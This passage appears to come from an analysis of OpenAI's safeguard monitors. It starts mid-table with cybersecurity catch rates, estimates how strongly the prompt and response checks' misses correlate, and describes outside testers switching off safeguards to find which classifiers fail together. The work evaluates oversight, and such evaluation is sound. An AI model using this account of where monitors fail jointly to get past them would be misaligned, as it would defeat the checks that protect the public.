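| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

OpenAI doesn't say whether the three catch rates cover the same cases. If they do, and a case counts as caught overall when either check flags it, the system misses about four times as many cases as it would if the two checks failed independently. The correlation φ between the two checks' misses is then 0.39 for biology and 0.82 for cybersecurity, where the highest possible value is 0.87. Checking cybersecurity prompts as well as responses would add less than one percentage point to the share caught.

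Such a large overlap would not be surprising, since the same monitoring system makes both checks. The cases were deliberately difficult, so miss rates are probably lower in ordinary use. OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitors and the model's trained refusals fail on the same request, so outsiders can't tell whether training the two separately for biology has made their failures less correlated.

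Outside testers have had the access needed to find out which classifiers fail together. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI let the UK institute switch off selected protections to examine parts of the system separately. Testers could identify those classifiers by running the same attacks with each safeguard switched off in turn and recording every classifier's score on both blocked and successful attempts.
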